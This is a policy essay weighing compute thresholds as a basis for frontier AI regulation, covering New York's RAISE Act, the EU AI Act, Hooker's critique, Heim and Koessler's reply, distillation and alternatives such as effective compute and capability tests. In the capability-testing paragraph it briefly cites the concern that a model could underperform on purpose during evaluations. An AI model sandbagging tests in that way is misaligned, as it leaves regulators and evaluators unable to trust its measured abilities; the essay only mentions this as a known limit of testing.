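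The distillation clause does not appear to have survived. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* (January 2026) predicted that it would remain after the amendments the governor had negotiated, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the final definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and does not mention distillation. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (November 2026) gives the same definition. When the law takes effect in January 2027, a distilled model will apparently count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

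### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker made the fullest case against compute thresholds in July 2024, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She wrote that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. She also objected that an operation count doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from one without it. A single number also doesn't suit every kind of model. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, and a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming any riskier than earlier ones.

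Her main evidence that compute was losing its value came from a public leaderboard of open models. The best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. But she sorted these models by parameter count, so part of the gain could come from over-training, which raises a small model's training compute along with its score. Her individual examples are more convincing. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times as much as the Llama model.

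Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged what thresholds are for, since they defended compute only as a first filter. They also made three predictions or recommendations that later evidence can test:

- Post-training would be unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.
- Any weakening of the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual.
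- Regulators should count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and in the largest typical case about 14%.

The leapfrogging prediction failed within months. R1 equaled GPT-4.5 on GPQA and doubled its score on AIME after a pre-training run perhaps a hundredth of the size. But GPT-4.5 had no comparable reasoning training, and the prediction looks better for models built with the same methods. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as that trend predicted. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the forum post's ratio implies, so the gap in pre-training compute between R1 and GPT-4.5 may be nearer 70-fold.

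If efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold saving in pre-training compute would take about two years. Reasoning methods produced a saving of that size in a single step soon after Heim and Koessler published.

Of Heim and Koessler's recommendations, counting only pre-training compute has held up worst. If post-training compute begins at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, the two are equal after eight months. The EU's broader definition has proved better, although Heim and Koessler were right that little evidence linked post-training compute to performance when they wrote.

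Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds with a simpler argument, that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is a counterexample. Epoch AI also notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took more compute than most of its rivals but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, enough to strain regulators. Hooker feared that thresholds would be "decorative" because almost no deployed model exceeded them, but she was wrong about how many they would cover. A fixed threshold can cover too many models as computing gets cheaper and still miss some capable ones as methods improve.

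On balance, the evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's account of how compute loses its value, and Heim and Koessler's limited defense of it as a way to find many of the leading models. It does not support treating models below the threshold as safe. Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing AI through compute, conceded in 2024 that hardware and software progress would erode many compute-based measures. Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability. Neither side had measurements of how much harm is caused by models trained with different amounts of compute, so Hooker's broader claim about risk remains untested.

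### Supplements to a compute threshold

Effective compute, which credits a model for better methods, seems the natural correction. Heim and Koessler compare a successful version to GDP per capita, since it would be a single figure for AI performance. But it is hard to calculate, partly because the result depends on the benchmark. R1's effective compute was about equal to GPT-4.5's on GPQA, higher on AIME and lower on SimpleQA. The forum post also lowers its estimate of the gap in pre-training compute between the two models from 100–200 times to 70–140 times, to allow for R1's mixture-of-experts design and possible over-training. These adjustments are guesses, and two companies disputing a legal threshold would make different ones.

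Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. But Heim and Koessler note that small changes in wording can alter the results, that testers can't easily prove a model lacks an ability, and that a model could underperform on purpose. They propose testing only the models that exceed the compute threshold. This would clear models that the threshold flags unnecessarily, but it would still miss capable models below the threshold, since nobody has to test them. To catch a model like R1, regulators would need a separate trigger for testing, such as a high score on a cheap public benchmark.

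Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that a company may not escape the EU AI Act's systemic-risk classification by distilling a large model into one below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because Article 51 also allows classification based on benchmarks and other technical indicators. One criterion for designation by the Commission is a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation is therefore the most direct answer to distillation, but the Commission usually cannot notice a model until people are using it.

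Revenue tests, such as California's $500 million minimum, which New York has now adopted, exempt small companies but don't extend the law to efficient models, because the developer must also have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with high revenue is outside these laws if all its models stay below 10²⁶. If legislators made revenue an alternative to the compute threshold instead of an additional condition, the laws would also cover that company's distilled models, though not those of a small laboratory.

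Regulators could also let the threshold change over time. Hooker proposes ranking models each year on several measures and examining the top 5–10%, much as the EU defines its poverty line relative to median income. This would keep some models under scrutiny every year, even when none was dangerous, and developers would not know before training whether a model was covered. Her employer at the time, Cohere, develops language models and so had a commercial interest in the rules. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, likewise recommends thresholds that change over time and additional criteria, along with clearer rules for counting operations.

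Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest model's compute. After GPT-4.5, the threshold would have been roughly 2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still many times R1's pre-training compute.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a two-part threshold that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and some models above a lower figure. It is difficult to decide which of the smaller models to include. If the rule depends on how much compute people use to run a model, then whether it applies depends on the user as well as the developer, and it could cover one customer's use of a model but not another's use of the same model.
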